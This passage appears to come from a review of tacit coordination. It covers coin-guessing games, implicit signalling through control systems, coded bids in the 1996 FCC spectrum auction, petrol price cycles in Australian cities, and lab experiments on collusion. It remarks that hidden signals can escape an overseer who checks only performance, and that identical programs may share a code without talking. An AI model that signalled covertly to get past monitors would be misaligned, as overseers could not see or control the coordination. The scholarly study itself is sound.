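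Information may also have to flow both ways, as it would between two sellers who each see only their own sales. In another of Finch's games, Nature draws a number from 1 to 4 each round. Alice knows in advance whether each number will be odd or even, and Bob knows whether it will be low or high. Without signals, they can win half the rounds by naming only 1 or 4, each choosing the one that fits what they know. They do better if they use every third round to signal. A choice among four numbers carries two bits, so each can tell the other what they know about the next two numbers. They then win those two rounds for certain and the signaling round with probability 1/16, for an average of 0.6875. The best possible average is about 0.734.

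### When the partner sees less

Cuff and Zhao also considered a harder version of the coin game, in which Bob sees Alice's past guesses but never the coin, and does not learn the score until the end. The best possible score is still 0.81, although the three-round plan no longer works because Bob can't tell which rounds he lost and therefore which guesses were signals.

The team needs a different kind of code to reach it. Before the game, Alice and Bob number the sequences of guesses Bob might make over a long block. They also sort all of Alice's possible sequences at random into groups, one for each number. During play, Alice finds the number of the sequence that would serve Bob best in the next block, then searches the group with that number for a sequence that also scores well in the current block. Bob looks up which group her guesses belong to and plays the sequence with that number next.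 Alice can nearly always find a suitable sequence as long as there are fewer groups than sequences that score well, which is the general condition again.

Other restrictions on what the players know do lower the score. If Alice learns each toss only when she guesses it, her signals are useless because past tosses don't help predict the next one, and the team's score falls back to 0.5. A firm can signal its costs more effectively, because costs change slowly and last week's figure is still of some use to a rival.

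Bob may also misread Alice's actions. *Coordination in distributed networks via coded actions with application to power control* (2015) covers this case by counting only the part of Alice's freedom that shows up in what Bob observes. It also identifies two differences between actions and a telephone line. The sender cannot choose signals solely for how well they communicate, because the same choices affect the payoff. What the receiver observes may also depend on the state of the world and the receiver's own actions. For example, a seller's sales may depend on demand and its own price as well as its rival's price.

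### Signals through a machine

Engineers have recently worked out similar limits for control systems, such as an autopilot that keeps an aircraft level with small corrections. Chen and Gunduz (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems*, study systems that follow the rule

next state = *a* × state + *b* × correction + noise

The cost in each step is the square of the deviation from the desired state plus *g* times the square of the correction. An observer who can see the state and knows this rule and the controller's usual policy can predict the system's next state. Any difference between the prediction and the result is random noise plus whatever the controller has deliberately added. The controller can use that addition to send a message through the system.

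Chen and Gunduz prove that the best method is to calculate the ordinary optimal correction and add a random-looking signal to it. The engineer can therefore design the control and the code separately. For a system with a single state variable that both sides see exactly, the *capacity*, meaning the highest rate at which the observer can read messages reliably, is

½ log₂(1 + *V* / (*J* + *gW* / *b*²)) bits per step

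*J* is the lowest average cost the controller could achieve if it sent nothing, *V* is the extra cost it may incur, and *W* is the variance of the noise.

Suppose *a*, *b*, *g* and *W* all equal 1, so the lowest cost *J* is 1.618. A controller that may exceed this cost by 10% can send 0.043 bits per step, or one bit every 23 steps. Identifying one of eight plans would then take about 70 steps. At twice the lowest cost, the controller can send 0.35 bits per step, and a full bit per step requires almost six times the lowest cost. If the noise variance doubles and *V* stays the same, the controller in the 10% case needs about 46 steps per bit, because *J* rises in proportion to the noise.

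The formula gives zero capacity when the controller may not incur any extra cost, but larger systems can be exceptions. If the controller can vary its correction in a direction that affects the state but not the cost, the capacity is unlimited. The last digits of an auction bid are a similar case, but their capacity is limited because a bid has only so many digits.

Jahangiri and Talebi (2025), in *Integrated Control and Communication in LQG Systems*, found a less obvious exception. In their setting, the controller and the observer share the same noisy measurements of the state. In an example with two state variables, the controller can send information at a positive rate while keeping its performance as close to optimal as it likes. It puts part of the message into its first few inputs, then uses later inputs to help the observer work out the earlier ones. An overseer who checked only for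 lost performance might therefore miss the message. Nobody has yet found an explicit code that achieves this rate for systems in general. When the two sides have different measurements, the capacity is still unknown, though Chen and Gunduz give a rate that the controller can achieve.

Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, study systems with a finite number of states and actions, where the receiver sees the states but not the actions. The capacity then depends on how much each new state reveals about the action that led to it, so choosing between two actions with the same effects conveys no information.

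So far the message has made the controller's job harder, but it can also help enough to make up for that. In *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel*, Chen and Gündüz (2026) consider two controllers that steer one system when only the leader knows the target. In each step the leader adds a signal to its input, and the follower uses the system's response to improve its estimate of the target. The leader sees the same response, so it can calculate the follower's estimate and signal only the remaining error in the next step. In one dimension, a signal as strong as the noise halves the variance of that error in each step, leaving about 3% of the original variance after five steps.

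In a simulated system with four state variables and three different targets, the cost when the leader worked alone was typically more than twice what it would have been if the leader could have told the follower the target. When the leader signaled through the system, the cost came close to that ideal. Making the early signals stronger let the follower learn the target sooner, but it disturbed the system more and raised the total cost.

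### What the limits assume

All these results assume that the sender and receiver agreed on a code beforehand. Finch lets Alice and Bob agree on a plan up to an hour before the game. Without that plan, Bob would see Alice guess wrong and would not know whether she was naming the next toss, the majority of the next three, or nothing. Chen and Gündüz fix their leader's and follower's rules in advance, and Wu and colleagues train their sender and receiver together. Agents that have to learn a code from nothing face a harder problem. Banning messages once play begins does not remove a code the agents already share, and two copies of the same program might share one without having exchanged a message.

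The code can also be enormous. To get near 0.81 with Cuff and Zhao's method, Alice and Bob need a list of about 2⁴⁵ (35 trillion) sequences for a block of 100 rounds. Practical codes are shorter or have more structure, and many fall short of the limit, as the three-round plan does.

The observer must also know what the sender would have done without a message. Engineers can assume this knowledge with an autopilot, but a petrol station owner rarely knows a rival's costs well enough to tell a signal from an ordinary price change. That uncertainty adds noise. Bob has no reason to doubt Alice, because they share every win. But a seller that would profit from misleading its rival may not be believed, even if it has enough freedom in its actions to send a message.

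## Records of auctions and petrol prices

Some of the companies that bid for American radio licences in 1996 used their bids to tell rivals which licences to leave alone. Nobody has shown that they agreed on a code beforehand. Petrol retailers in two Australian cities later found new ways to raise prices together, apparently by reading each other's prices. Computers logged the moves in all three markets as they happened, so economists can follow the coordination step by step.

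### Coded bids for radio licences

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio spectrum, divided the country into 493 numbered markets and offered three mobile-phone licences in each, labelled D, E and F. It sold all 1,479 licences in one auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. In each round, companies could bid on as many licences as their deposits allowed. The FCC then published every bid with the bidder's name. The highest bid on each licence stood until someone raised it, typically by at least 10%. Bidding on every licence stayed open until a round passed with no new bids, which took 276 rounds.

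The FCC wanted the licences to go to the companies that valued them most. The technology was new, and an open auction let bidders learn from each other what a licence might be worth. The auction rules also restricted what bidders could disclose about their strategies during the bidding. Bidders thus faced something close to a ban on messages, while all their actions were public.

The bidders also had good reason to share out the licences early. In an example from Cramton and Schwartz (1999), *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, two bidders compete for two identical licences as the price rises from zero. One values each licence at $80 and knows only that the other's value lies somewhere between $0 and $100. The other has just cut its demand to a single licence. If the first bidder does the same, the auction ends and it gets a licence worth $80 for almost nothing. If it keeps bidding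 for both, it has an 80% chance of outlasting the other and then pays $40 per licence on average, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 2 × ($80 − $40) = $64, so it does better to settle for one. Both bidders in the example cut their demand immediately, without needing signals. In the real auction the licences differed, so bidders first had to find out who would insist on which.

USWest and McLeod both wanted the D licence for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. By round 59 the price had reached $875,000. In that round USWest also bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod's bid of $287,000 had stood unchallenged for 35 rounds. The last three digits were Rochester's market number. McLeod retook Waterloo in the next round for $345,000, $58,000 more than its old bid, but bid on Rochester again in round 62. In round 64 USWest outbid it there and bid $62,378 for McLeod's licence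 in Marshalltown. McLeod retook Marshalltown for $69,000 and left Rochester to USWest at $1,059,000.

Three free digits carry about ten bits, more than enough to name any of the 493 markets, and can add at most $999 to a bid. Here they added $378 to $313,000, or about 0.1%, and USWest would have paid that only if McLeod had let it keep Waterloo. In the earlier engineering example, sending one bit every 23 steps raised the controller's cost by 10%. The bidders did not have to agree on a code, because the FCC had in effect published one when it numbered the markets.

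The digits alone were close to cheap talk. McLeod had a reason to take them seriously because the rest of the bid cost it $58,000 to undo and put USWest at risk of having to buy Waterloo.

Without the digits, McLeod might have misunderstood the bid. In *United States v. Omnipoint Corp.; United States v. 21st Century Bidding Corp* (1998), Department of Justice lawyers list other reasons for a sudden bid. A company may have wanted the licence all along, changed its strategy, spotted a bargain or needed to bid on something to stay eligible for later rounds. The lawyers argue that Omnipoint used codes to remove this ambiguity.

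The US Department of Justice sued Omnipoint, Mercury and 21st Century in November 1998, alleging that coded bids had led to agreements on licences in Toledo, Lubbock and Indianapolis. Its head of antitrust, Joel Klein, said the invitations in these bids were "as clear and unmistakable" as those that companies make in person or by phone, according to the department's *Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices* (1998). The companies settled without admitting anything, so no court decided in these suits whether a coded bid and a rival's retreat amount to an agreement.

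### Retaliation without a code

Bidders could make the same threat without encoding it in the digits of a bid. NorthCoast and NextWave had just outbid each other three rounds in a row for Canton, Ohio. NorthCoast then bid $1,339,011 for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had held the high bid for more than a hundred rounds. NorthCoast ended many of its bids in 011 as a signature, so those digits were not a code. NextWave apparently understood the threat from the timing and the choice of market. It took Harrisburg back for $256,000 more than its old bid and stopped bidding on Canton.

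To find retaliatory bids, Cramton and Schwartz wrote a program that searched all 23,157 bids. It looked for a company that bid in a market where it had shown no interest for ten rounds, against a rival that had outbid it on another licence within the last two rounds. The company also had to be bidding for that other licence at about the same time. The program returned 559 candidates, which they checked by hand and reduced to 37 bouts of retaliation. They counted a bout as successful if the retaliating company placed the winning bid on the licence it wanted within five rounds.

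| | Bouts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| With coded digits | 23 | 12 |
| Without coded digits | 14 | 7 |

Retaliation succeeded about half the time with or without a code. This suggests that a rule against coded digits would not have stopped retaliation, and the FCC's later switch to fixed bid steps removed only the digits. The numbers are small, and they were affected by a hand check in which Cramton and Schwartz excluded some uncoded bids that had worked at once, because these could have been coincidences, and others that had failed once with no second attempt.

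AT&T used coded digits in round 20 and drove a rival out of Birmingham, Alabama, then retaliated three more times without them. It may have decided that the code was not worth the risk. Cramton and Schwartz suspect that a company of its size had too much to lose if the FCC noticed.

### What the signallers paid

Only six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly, but they won 476 of the 1,479 licences, covering about 40% of the spectrum by population. On the D and E blocks they paid about $2.50 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. On the F block, where small companies had discounts and competition was stronger, both groups paid about $1.66.

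Much of the gap on the D and E blocks comes from Sprint, which did not signal and paid $6.16 per person. The other non-signallers paid $3.58. Cramton and Schwartz therefore adjusted for Sprint and for each market's population, income and early competition. They estimated that signallers paid $3.06, 31% less than the $4.41 paid by the rest. A similar adjustment on the F block gave $1.23 for signallers and $1.47 for the rest, though that result is statistically weaker.

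Licences in markets where bidders signalled were hardly cheaper than those in comparable markets. Cramton and Schwartz used prices in markets without signals to predict what the licences won by retaliation should have cost. They estimated the government's loss at $12–17 million, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. More than half of the loss came from a single licence in Seattle. Retaliation also raised the prices of the licences bidders targeted, which returned about $5.5 million to the government.

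Cramton and Schwartz give two reasons why these small losses may mislead. A company had no need to retaliate unless a rival was already driving up the price. In Rochester, for example, the price nearly doubled between round 46 and the end of the fight. And if fear of retaliation kept rivals away from other licences, the savings would show up in markets where nobody had signalled. Price wars can mislead in a similar way, because they lower prices while they last but can keep them high the rest of the time.

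This explanation fits the signallers' low prices elsewhere, but those prices could also mean that the six companies were simply better at finding licences that few others wanted. The adjustment for early competition partly accounts for this, though it relies on a count of who bid in the first five rounds. The evidence that companies signalled is much stronger than the evidence on how much they saved.

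### Perth: learning to raise prices on Thursdays

Unlike bidders in a single auction, petrol stations face the same rivals every day. From January 2001, a state programme in Perth, Western Australia, called Fuelwatch required retailers to submit each station's price for the next day by 2 pm. The government published all the prices online at 2:30 pm, and stations had to charge them for 24 hours from 6 am. Retailers therefore chose their prices simultaneously, once a day, and then saw what everyone else had chosen. A station that raised its price alone could not reverse the increase for a full day.

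For *Learning to Coordinate* (2019), Byrne and de Roos collected 1.6 million of these prices from 687 stations, covering the years up to 2015. Most stations followed a cycle, raising the price by about 11 cents a litre in one day and then trimming it day by day until the next jump. Until 2009, the jumps came on any day of the week, one to five weeks apart.

BP, the largest retailer with 22% of the stations, had restarted the cycle several times after shocks such as the hurricanes that disrupted oil supplies in 2005. It did so again in April 2009, when its stations began raising prices every Wednesday. The other big chains, Caltex and the supermarkets Coles and Woolworths, followed each Thursday, so BP charged more than its rivals for one day a week.

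In August, Caltex moved its price increase to Friday, and the others did the same, except BP, which kept raising its prices on Wednesdays. For four months, BP's stations were 10–15% more expensive than its competitors' two days a week. In December, BP switched to Fridays as well. With no company raising prices first, the cycle broke down and a price war followed.

One week in March 2010, BP kept its prices unchanged on Wednesday and raised them at 38 stations on Thursday. A week later, Caltex, Coles and Woolworths all raised theirs on Thursday, and BP went back to raising prices first, on Wednesday, but now at only some of its stations. The pattern held for about ten weeks. Then BP again waited until Thursday to raise its prices. Caltex raised its prices that day too, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday.

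Goyal and Janssen's objection that any record of past play fits many rules applies here. Ten weeks of increases fitted both "raise prices on Thursday" and "raise prices the day after BP does". Caltex acted on the first rule, while Coles and Woolworths behaved as if following the second. BP could tell the rules apart only by breaking its own pattern, and the week after doing so it went back to leading on Wednesdays.

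In 2011, BP skipped two more Wednesdays, and this time all the big chains raised their prices on Thursday without a leader. BP had also been cutting the number of stations it led with, from its whole network in 2009 to 17 in mid-2010 and usually ten or fewer in 2012. From 2011 it also rotated them around the city, so that no single station got a reputation for high prices. After three more trial weeks, it stopped leading for good in August 2012. Byrne and de Roos call the skipped weeks experiments.

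The retailers also learned how fast to cut their prices between jumps. BP tried cuts of exactly 2 cents a day from April to June 2009 and resumed them in March 2010. A month later, between 55% and 68% of stations at each of the four big chains were making the same cut, and by January 2012 the figures ranged from 67% at Caltex to 94% at Woolworths. These cuts let each chain easily check whether another was undercutting.

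Fixed cuts also made it easy to raise the whole week's prices. Six daily cuts of 2 cents lower the price by 12 cents between Thursday and the following Wednesday, so the week's average price is 6 cents below the Thursday peak. Raising the peak by a cent raises the price on every other day by a cent. While BP still led, the other chains copied its Wednesday price on Thursday, and in at least 90% of weeks the typical Thursday price at each big chain matched it exactly. BP raised its Wednesday margin (the price minus the wholesale cost) from 14.2 cents in March 2010 to 17 cents in July 2012.

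When BP stopped leading, Thursday prices became less uniform, but 91% of the big chains' prices were still within 2 cents of the median. A station that overshot by 1 or 2 cents usually cut its price by 3 or 4 cents on Friday, which brought it back in line. Stations overshot about three times as often as they undershot, and the typical Thursday margin rose from 16 cents to 19 by January 2015. The chains could therefore keep raising prices without a leader once they had a common pattern to return to.

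In Perth, margins averaged 4.85 cents a litre over all days before March 2010 and 10.01 cents afterwards. Margins also grew in the rest of the country, so events in Perth don't account for the whole rise. Byrne and de Roos estimate that Perth's margins rose by 3.49 cents more than those in other Australian cities. That estimate uses the months after the 2008–09 oil shock as its baseline, and other periods and methods give figures as low as 1.00 cent. But retailers in other cities were also changing how they set prices, and if some of those changes were collusive, the comparison understates how far Perth's prices rose above competitive ones.

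Price leadership like Perth's also arose in Norway, which had no rules like Fuelwatch's. *Coordination and price leadership in an unregulated environment* (Tveito, 2019) found that the country's largest petrol chain led its rivals to a new pricing pattern with higher margins.

### Melbourne: bargaining over hours

Melbourne's retailers could change their prices at any time of day. The big chains subscribed to a private service called Informed Sources. Most of them sent it their stations' prices every 15 minutes, and they could see everyone else's through it. Drivers could see only a limited part of the data, twice a day.

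*Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) covers how these chains changed their pricing between 2007 and 2013. At first they raised prices together every Wednesday, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, an account of Byrne's talk on the study. BP and Coles led, and Woolworths and other smaller retailers followed some hours later. The delay rewarded the followers for going along with the increase, because they were cheaper during those hours and took some of the leaders' customers.

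Nobody had set the size of this payment, so the chains bargained over it through the timing of their price increases. Woolworths could ask for more by waiting longer. If the leaders thought it had waited too long, they could refuse by letting the price cycle collapse. They once priced below wholesale cost for four weeks running, which Byrne interprets as both a punishment and a way of telling Woolworths that its "proposal for two extra hours of delay" was unacceptable. As the dispute went on, the day of the increase moved from Wednesday to Thursday, Friday, Saturday and eventually Monday. Byrne describes 18 months of chaos, in which drivers who shopped around did well because one chain was often much cheaper than another.

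The value of an hour's delay depends on the margin at the bottom of the cycle, because a chain that waits is still selling at the bottom price. If it sells an extra 50,000 litres an hour while its rivals charge more, each hour of waiting earns it an extra $2,500 at a margin of 5 cents a litre, but nothing at a margin of zero. Margins at the bottom of Melbourne's cycle started near zero and rose to almost 5 cents by the middle of the period. The leaders probably made delay more attractive by trying to earn more at the bottom of the cycle.

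The chains eventually settled on an arrangement in which this mattered less. Prices fell until the margin at the bottom of the cycle was close to zero again. A leader would then raise prices at a handful of stations and wait for its competitors to do the same before going further, so an increase took several days to spread. The cycle became longer and harder for drivers to predict. Reaching this arrangement took about five years, including three of unsuccessful bargaining. According to *Negotiating Coordination*, margins were 30% higher by the end.

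Perth's retailers had a similar dispute when Caltex moved its increase to Friday, but the shortest possible delay there was a whole day. Byrne thinks Perth changed faster and more smoothly because its retailers could not argue over hours. The two records partly support this. Most of Perth's chains were raising prices on Thursdays within months of the price war, though BP continued to lead for another two years.

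### A few stations as a message

Melbourne's detailed price records are confidential, so *Informed Sources and the Role of Platforms for Facilitating Anticompetitive Communication* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) uses public data from Sydney to show how a few stations could signal a price increase. In Sydney, the same chains could watch each other on a government website. Byrne and two co-authors had worked for the competition regulator in its case against Informed Sources and the retailers, while de Roos had worked for 7-Eleven, one of the companies it sued.

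On the morning of 4 April 2017, Woolworths raised the price at three Sydney stations to 137.9 cents, roughly 20 cents more than others were charging. Caltex did the same at one station that afternoon. The next day, Caltex tried 133.9 cents at one station for three hours. On 6 April, BP raised its price to 137.9 cents at 16 stations and to 139.9 at one. Within two hours, Woolworths and Caltex had raised their prices to 139.9 at a combined 15 stations, and hundreds of other stations across the city later charged that price.

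Byrne and colleagues call these early price rises flares and found 132 of them before 18 general increases. In 59% of cases the flare exactly matched the price the chain later charged. Most of the stations involved sent only one flare in the 16 months, and chains tended to choose stations with few competitors nearby. A driver would have had little chance of spotting the pattern, but a chain with the full data could sort several hundred prices and see at once which had jumped.

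A flare costs a retailer very little. Caltex had 80 stations in the sample. If they all sold equal amounts around the clock, losing every customer at one station for three hours would cost Caltex less than 0.2% of a day's sales. The retailers' situation is therefore close to the one in MacLeod's theory, where firms announce price changes in advance and so lose no customers while they wait for a response. A ban on messages does not rule out flares, because each one is a real price at which drivers can buy petrol.

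The count of 132 is limited because Byrne and colleagues looked for flares only in the week before a general increase. Their figures do not show how often a few stations raised prices sharply and no general increase followed. If that happened often, a rival could infer much less from a single flare than the 59% suggests. The April 2017 sequence is more persuasive because the chains appear to respond to one another.

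### Intent, unseen contact and the missing comparison

Records of bids and prices show what companies did and when, but their reasons must be inferred. The inference is strongest for coded bids. A random ending has a one in 1,000 chance of naming a particular market, and USWest bid against McLeod in two places with endings that named the same contested market. But endings had other uses. More than 1,500 bids ended in a 1, probably to beat a rival's round number by a dollar. Cramton and Schwartz call their reading a hypothesis and say the apparent signals could be coincidences.

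Byrne and de Roos checked whether wholesale costs, economic shocks or recent trouble in coordinating prices could explain the timing of BP's skipped Wednesdays, and found that they could not. This makes a deliberate test more likely without proving it. Witnesses can sometimes provide evidence too. RCR Wireless, a trade publication, reported that High Plains, Mercury's target in the auction, complained to the FCC that Mercury had driven it out of Lubbock with coded bids. The complaint shows that High Plains understood the code, although the company had a commercial interest in the outcome.

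None of these records can rule out private communication, so BusinessThink's article goes too far in describing the Melbourne retailers as coordinating without speaking to each other at all. Byrne and de Roos say they cannot exclude explicit communication in Perth. The best evidence against private communication is how badly the coordination sometimes went. If managers had been talking, Coles and Woolworths would hardly have raised their prices a day late in 2010, and Melbourne's chains would probably have taken less than five years to settle a dispute over a delay of a few hours. Petrol cartels that did use the phone coordinated much faster. Byrne cites one in Quebec whose members made up to 65 calls in a day to arrange a single increase. In the auction, a bidder that could contact its rival privately would have been foolish to put its offer in a public record. Still, cartels that talk also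 have misunderstandings and price wars, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

Estimating what prices would have been without coordination is even harder. In Lubbock, Mercury won the F licence for $2.33 million after High Plains gave up. High Plains then paid $2.38 million for the E licence there. Small companies got discounts and cheap loans on F licences, which roughly doubled what they could afford to bid, so High Plains might have bid as much as $4.76 million for the F licence if Mercury had kept bidding against it. In Melbourne, the 30% rise is measured from a starting point at which the chains were already raising their prices together every week. It therefore shows how much more they earned under the new arrangement, not how far prices were above the competitive level. Without knowing the competitive level, nobody can calculate a collusion index for any of these markets.

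Economists also chose these markets because something interesting had happened in them. The records show that people can coordinate through bids and prices, sometimes after years of trying, but provide little evidence of how often rivals try and fail.

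## Laboratory experiments with people

Experimenters can settle whether sellers spoke in private and what prices would have been without coordination, both of which market records leave open. They seat volunteers at separate computers, give them something to sell, and fix the costs and demand, so they know the competitive and monopoly prices in advance. They can give some groups a chat window and keep everything else the same. Participants keep what they earn, so they have a reason to want high prices. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, add that studies of real cartels cover only those that the authorities caught, while an experiment also shows the groups that fail.

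### Silence against talk

In Fonseca and Normann's markets, two, four, six or eight students sold the same product to 300 simulated buyers. Units cost nothing to supply. In every round, the sellers simultaneously chose a whole-number price from 0 to 100. Each buyer then bought one unit from the cheapest seller, at any price up to 100, and sellers who tied for the lowest price shared the market. Everyone then saw all the prices. The competitive price is 0 or 1 and the monopoly price is 100, so the selling price divided by 100 is almost exactly the collusion index.

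The groups played 29 rounds in silence, not knowing that they would later be able to chat. For the next 24 rounds, they had a minute to type messages to each other before setting their prices, but any agreements they made were not binding.

| Sellers | Average price in silence | Average price with chat | Gain from talk | Discount factor needed for a price of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 | 0.50 |
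| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 | 0.88 |

Prices were higher with chat in all 24 markets. Two sellers already captured half the monopoly profit without chat, so they had less to gain from it. Four sellers captured almost none of it without chat. Larger groups also captured almost none, but chat raised their profits less. The gain was therefore largest for four sellers, although with six markets of each size, even the difference between two and four sellers is only borderline statistically significant.

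The last column comes from the patience condition. A seller who undercuts takes the whole market instead of a share of 1/*n*, and competitive profit is zero, so the condition reduces to *d* ≥ (*n* − 1)/*n*. After the twentieth round of each half, the game continued with probability 5/6, or 0.83, which serves as the discount factor. In theory, four sellers could therefore have held a price of 100 without talking, and eight could not have held it even by talking. In the experiment, four silent sellers averaged 6 and eight talking sellers averaged 55. The condition is thus a poor predictor in both cases, and the silent groups of four must have had trouble settling on a plan or trusting each other to follow it.

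Some silent sellers posted high prices as signals, but one low price was enough to undercut them all. In groups of eight, the average posted price was 29, while buyers bought at an average price of 1.1. Fonseca and Normann attribute this gap mainly to the signalling sellers, who were more common in the larger groups.

Fonseca and Normann also ran six groups of four in the reverse order, with chat first. These groups averaged 89 while they could chat. After losing the chat window they averaged 67, compared with 6 for the groups that had not yet talked. Other groups of four played both halves in silence and averaged less than 6 in each, so practice does not explain the difference. Results varied widely between groups, and prices drifted down during the silent rounds. Still, a message ban seems to affect people much less if they have already talked, since they keep the plan they made and know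 that the others have followed it before.

Other experiments also found that the number of sellers affects whether they collude without communicating. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, had groups of two to five choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Pairs colluded to some extent, groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts for competing firms, and groups of four or five never colluded. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, also found that pairs colluded more easily without communicating than larger groups did. They add that firms in markets with few sellers may therefore have little reason to risk forming a cartel, so cartels need not be most common in those markets.

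### What talk adds

Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal (2016), in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, tested a case between no communication and chat, in which sellers could announce a price but not discuss it. The announcements did not bind sellers or directly affect their profits. The competitive price was 54 or 55, and the price that maximized joint profit was 102. Groups played at least 40 rounds.

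Price announcements helped two identical sellers coordinate on a high price. When one of the two had three times as many low-cost units as the other, announcements raised prices, but the sellers showed little sign of following a common plan. With more than two sellers, announcements did not produce collusion. Chat led to high prices in every case. In earlier experiments that Harrington and colleagues review, announcements raised prices at first, but prices then fell back towards the level without communication, while the effect of chat lasted. A seller who can only announce a price cannot ask whether the others agree, explain how to share the market, or reassure someone who is afraid of going first.

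Reassurance matters a good deal. In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) had pairs of students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player earned 90 points a round if both cooperated and 80 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 100 and the cooperator earned 70 in a mild version of the game or 0 in a harsh one. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.75.

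The patience condition requires only (100 − 90)/(100 − 80) = 0.5, so cooperation could last in both versions. The versions differ in what a player risks by cooperating first. Suppose the partner will either cooperate until someone defects or defect from the start. Against a cooperative partner, cooperating earns 20 points more than defecting over the whole game. Against a defector, it earns 10 points less in the mild version and 80 less in the harsh one. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if the player thinks the chance of a cooperative partner is at least 1/3 in the mild version, or at least 80% in the harsh one.

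Some pairs had a minute to chat before the first round, which did not change their payoffs. Chat raised first-round cooperation from 51% to 97% in the mild version and from 22% to 78% in the harsh one. Andres also asked players how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate. In the first harsh game, chat raised the average answer from 35% to 85%, just over the 80% needed to make cooperation worthwhile.

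### Signalling with prices

When sellers cannot talk to each other, an experimenter who sees a high price cannot tell whether the seller meant it as a signal or misjudged what the others would charge. Davis, Korenok and Reilly (2009), in *Cooperation without Coordination*, found a way to separate the two. Three students could each sell up to four units a round, at a cost of $2 a unit in laboratory money. A simulated buyer wanted seven units and would pay up to $6 for each. Any two sellers could supply all seven, so the one who charged the most sold nothing. The lowest price allowed was the competitive price of $3, at which each seller earned an average of $2.33 a round.

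Every group played 120 rounds of a few seconds each. The students then changed groups and played another 120, in which each seller also predicted the highest price the other two would post, for a prize of up to $1. A seller who posts a price above their own prediction expects to sell nothing in that round, so the obvious reason for posting it is to invite the others to charge more.

The 48 sellers sent 998 of these signals, about 21 each, or one every six rounds. More than a quarter went unseen because a rival charged more than the sender had predicted. At the competitive price, a signal cost its sender the $2.33 they would otherwise have earned. If the others were charging about $4, it cost the profit on three or four units, or $6 to $8.

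Rivals did respond to visible signals. In the round after a signal, the average price was an estimated 21 cents higher than it would otherwise have been, and an estimated half of that effect had faded after five rounds. Groups that signalled more did not collude more. The most collusive group that made predictions had a collusion index of 0.77 and sent only 15 visible signals, while another group sent 56 and had an index of 0.07. This comparison could hide a benefit from signalling, because groups whose prices keep collapsing have more reason to signal.

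The sellers' own habits predicted prices much better. Davis and colleagues counted how often each seller's price was above the previous round's highest price or within 5 cents of it. They invited back the nine sellers who had done this most and nine who had done it rarely. Without telling the sellers, they put the cooperative ones in groups together and the competitive ones in separate groups. The collusion index averaged 0.76 in the cooperative groups, almost four times the figure in the competitive ones. Only 18 people took part, but the gap is large, and it suggests that a seller may understand a high price as an invitation and still prefer to undercut it.

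These silent groups of three had an average index of 0.29 without predictions and 0.39 with them. That is more collusion than Huck and colleagues found among three firms, probably in part because there were many short rounds and a seller who signalled lost only a few seconds of trade.

### Auctions without talk

Bidders for several objects can divide them up, and their early bids can show who wants what. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, in *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, tested whether students would discover this without talking. Groups of two or five bid for two objects in up to 25 auctions against the same opponents. Each bidder's value for each object was a random number from 1 to 100 that the others could not see. Both objects stayed open for bidding until no one was bidding on either.

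Suppose Ann values A at 38 and B at 8, while Bob values A at 36 and B at 29. If they compete for both objects, Ann wins A for 36 and Bob wins B for 8, so they gain 2 and 21. Now suppose each opens on the object they value more and stops once the other is bidding elsewhere. Both open on A. When Ann bids 8, Bob could gain at most 27 by bidding 9, but he could gain 28 by buying B for 1. He switches to B, Ann stops bidding, and they gain 30 and 28. A bidder gives up very little by signaling with this sort of opening bid, because they want the object anyway.

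Kwasnica and Sherstyuk called a market collusive if its average price was less than half the competitive level. Only 3 of 30 inexperienced pairs colluded by this measure, compared with 10 of 18 pairs who had taken part in these auctions before. Among the experienced pairs, 82% of opening bids pointed to the object the bidder valued more in pairs that colluded, compared with 38% in pairs that competed. None of the 23 larger groups colluded, with or without experience.

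Some bidders adapted the scheme when the payoffs changed. In one version, owning both objects was worth an extra 50, which neither bidder got if they took one each. Five of 16 pairs of newcomers still colluded, usually by taking turns buying both objects cheaply in successive auctions. When the extra value was 101, collusion nearly disappeared, although in theory taking turns should have been even more attractive.

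Some bidders may also have punished their rivals. In 79 cases a bidder offered more than an object was worth to them in at least two auctions, and only one of these bidders was in a collusive market. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk think these bidders were retaliating against rivals who would not share. That is plausible, but people also overbid by mistake or out of irritation, and both are more likely when bidding is intense.

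### The coin-guessing game with real players

Alice and Bob in the coin-guessing game have no reason to undercut each other, so they only need a shared code. García-Gallego, Hernández-Rojas and Rodrigo-González, in *Endogenous vs. Exogenous Transmission of Information*, had 90 pairs of students in Valencia play the game in two blocks of 55 rounds. Thirty pairs could not chat. The other 60 could chat for three minutes before each block, but the chat closed before the informed player saw the sequence of tosses. They could use it only to agree on a code, and the informed player had to convey the tosses through guesses.

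| | Rounds won out of 55 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Silent pairs | 26.2 | 0.48 |
| Theory, no signalling | 27.5 | 0.50 |
| Pairs that could chat first | 31.9 | 0.58 |
| Theory, three-round plan | 39.0 | 0.71 |
| Theory, upper limit | 44.6 | 0.81 |

García-Gallego and colleagues give a theoretical maximum of 45.85, slightly above the maximum implied by the counting argument for the 0.81 limit. Participants fell far short of both.

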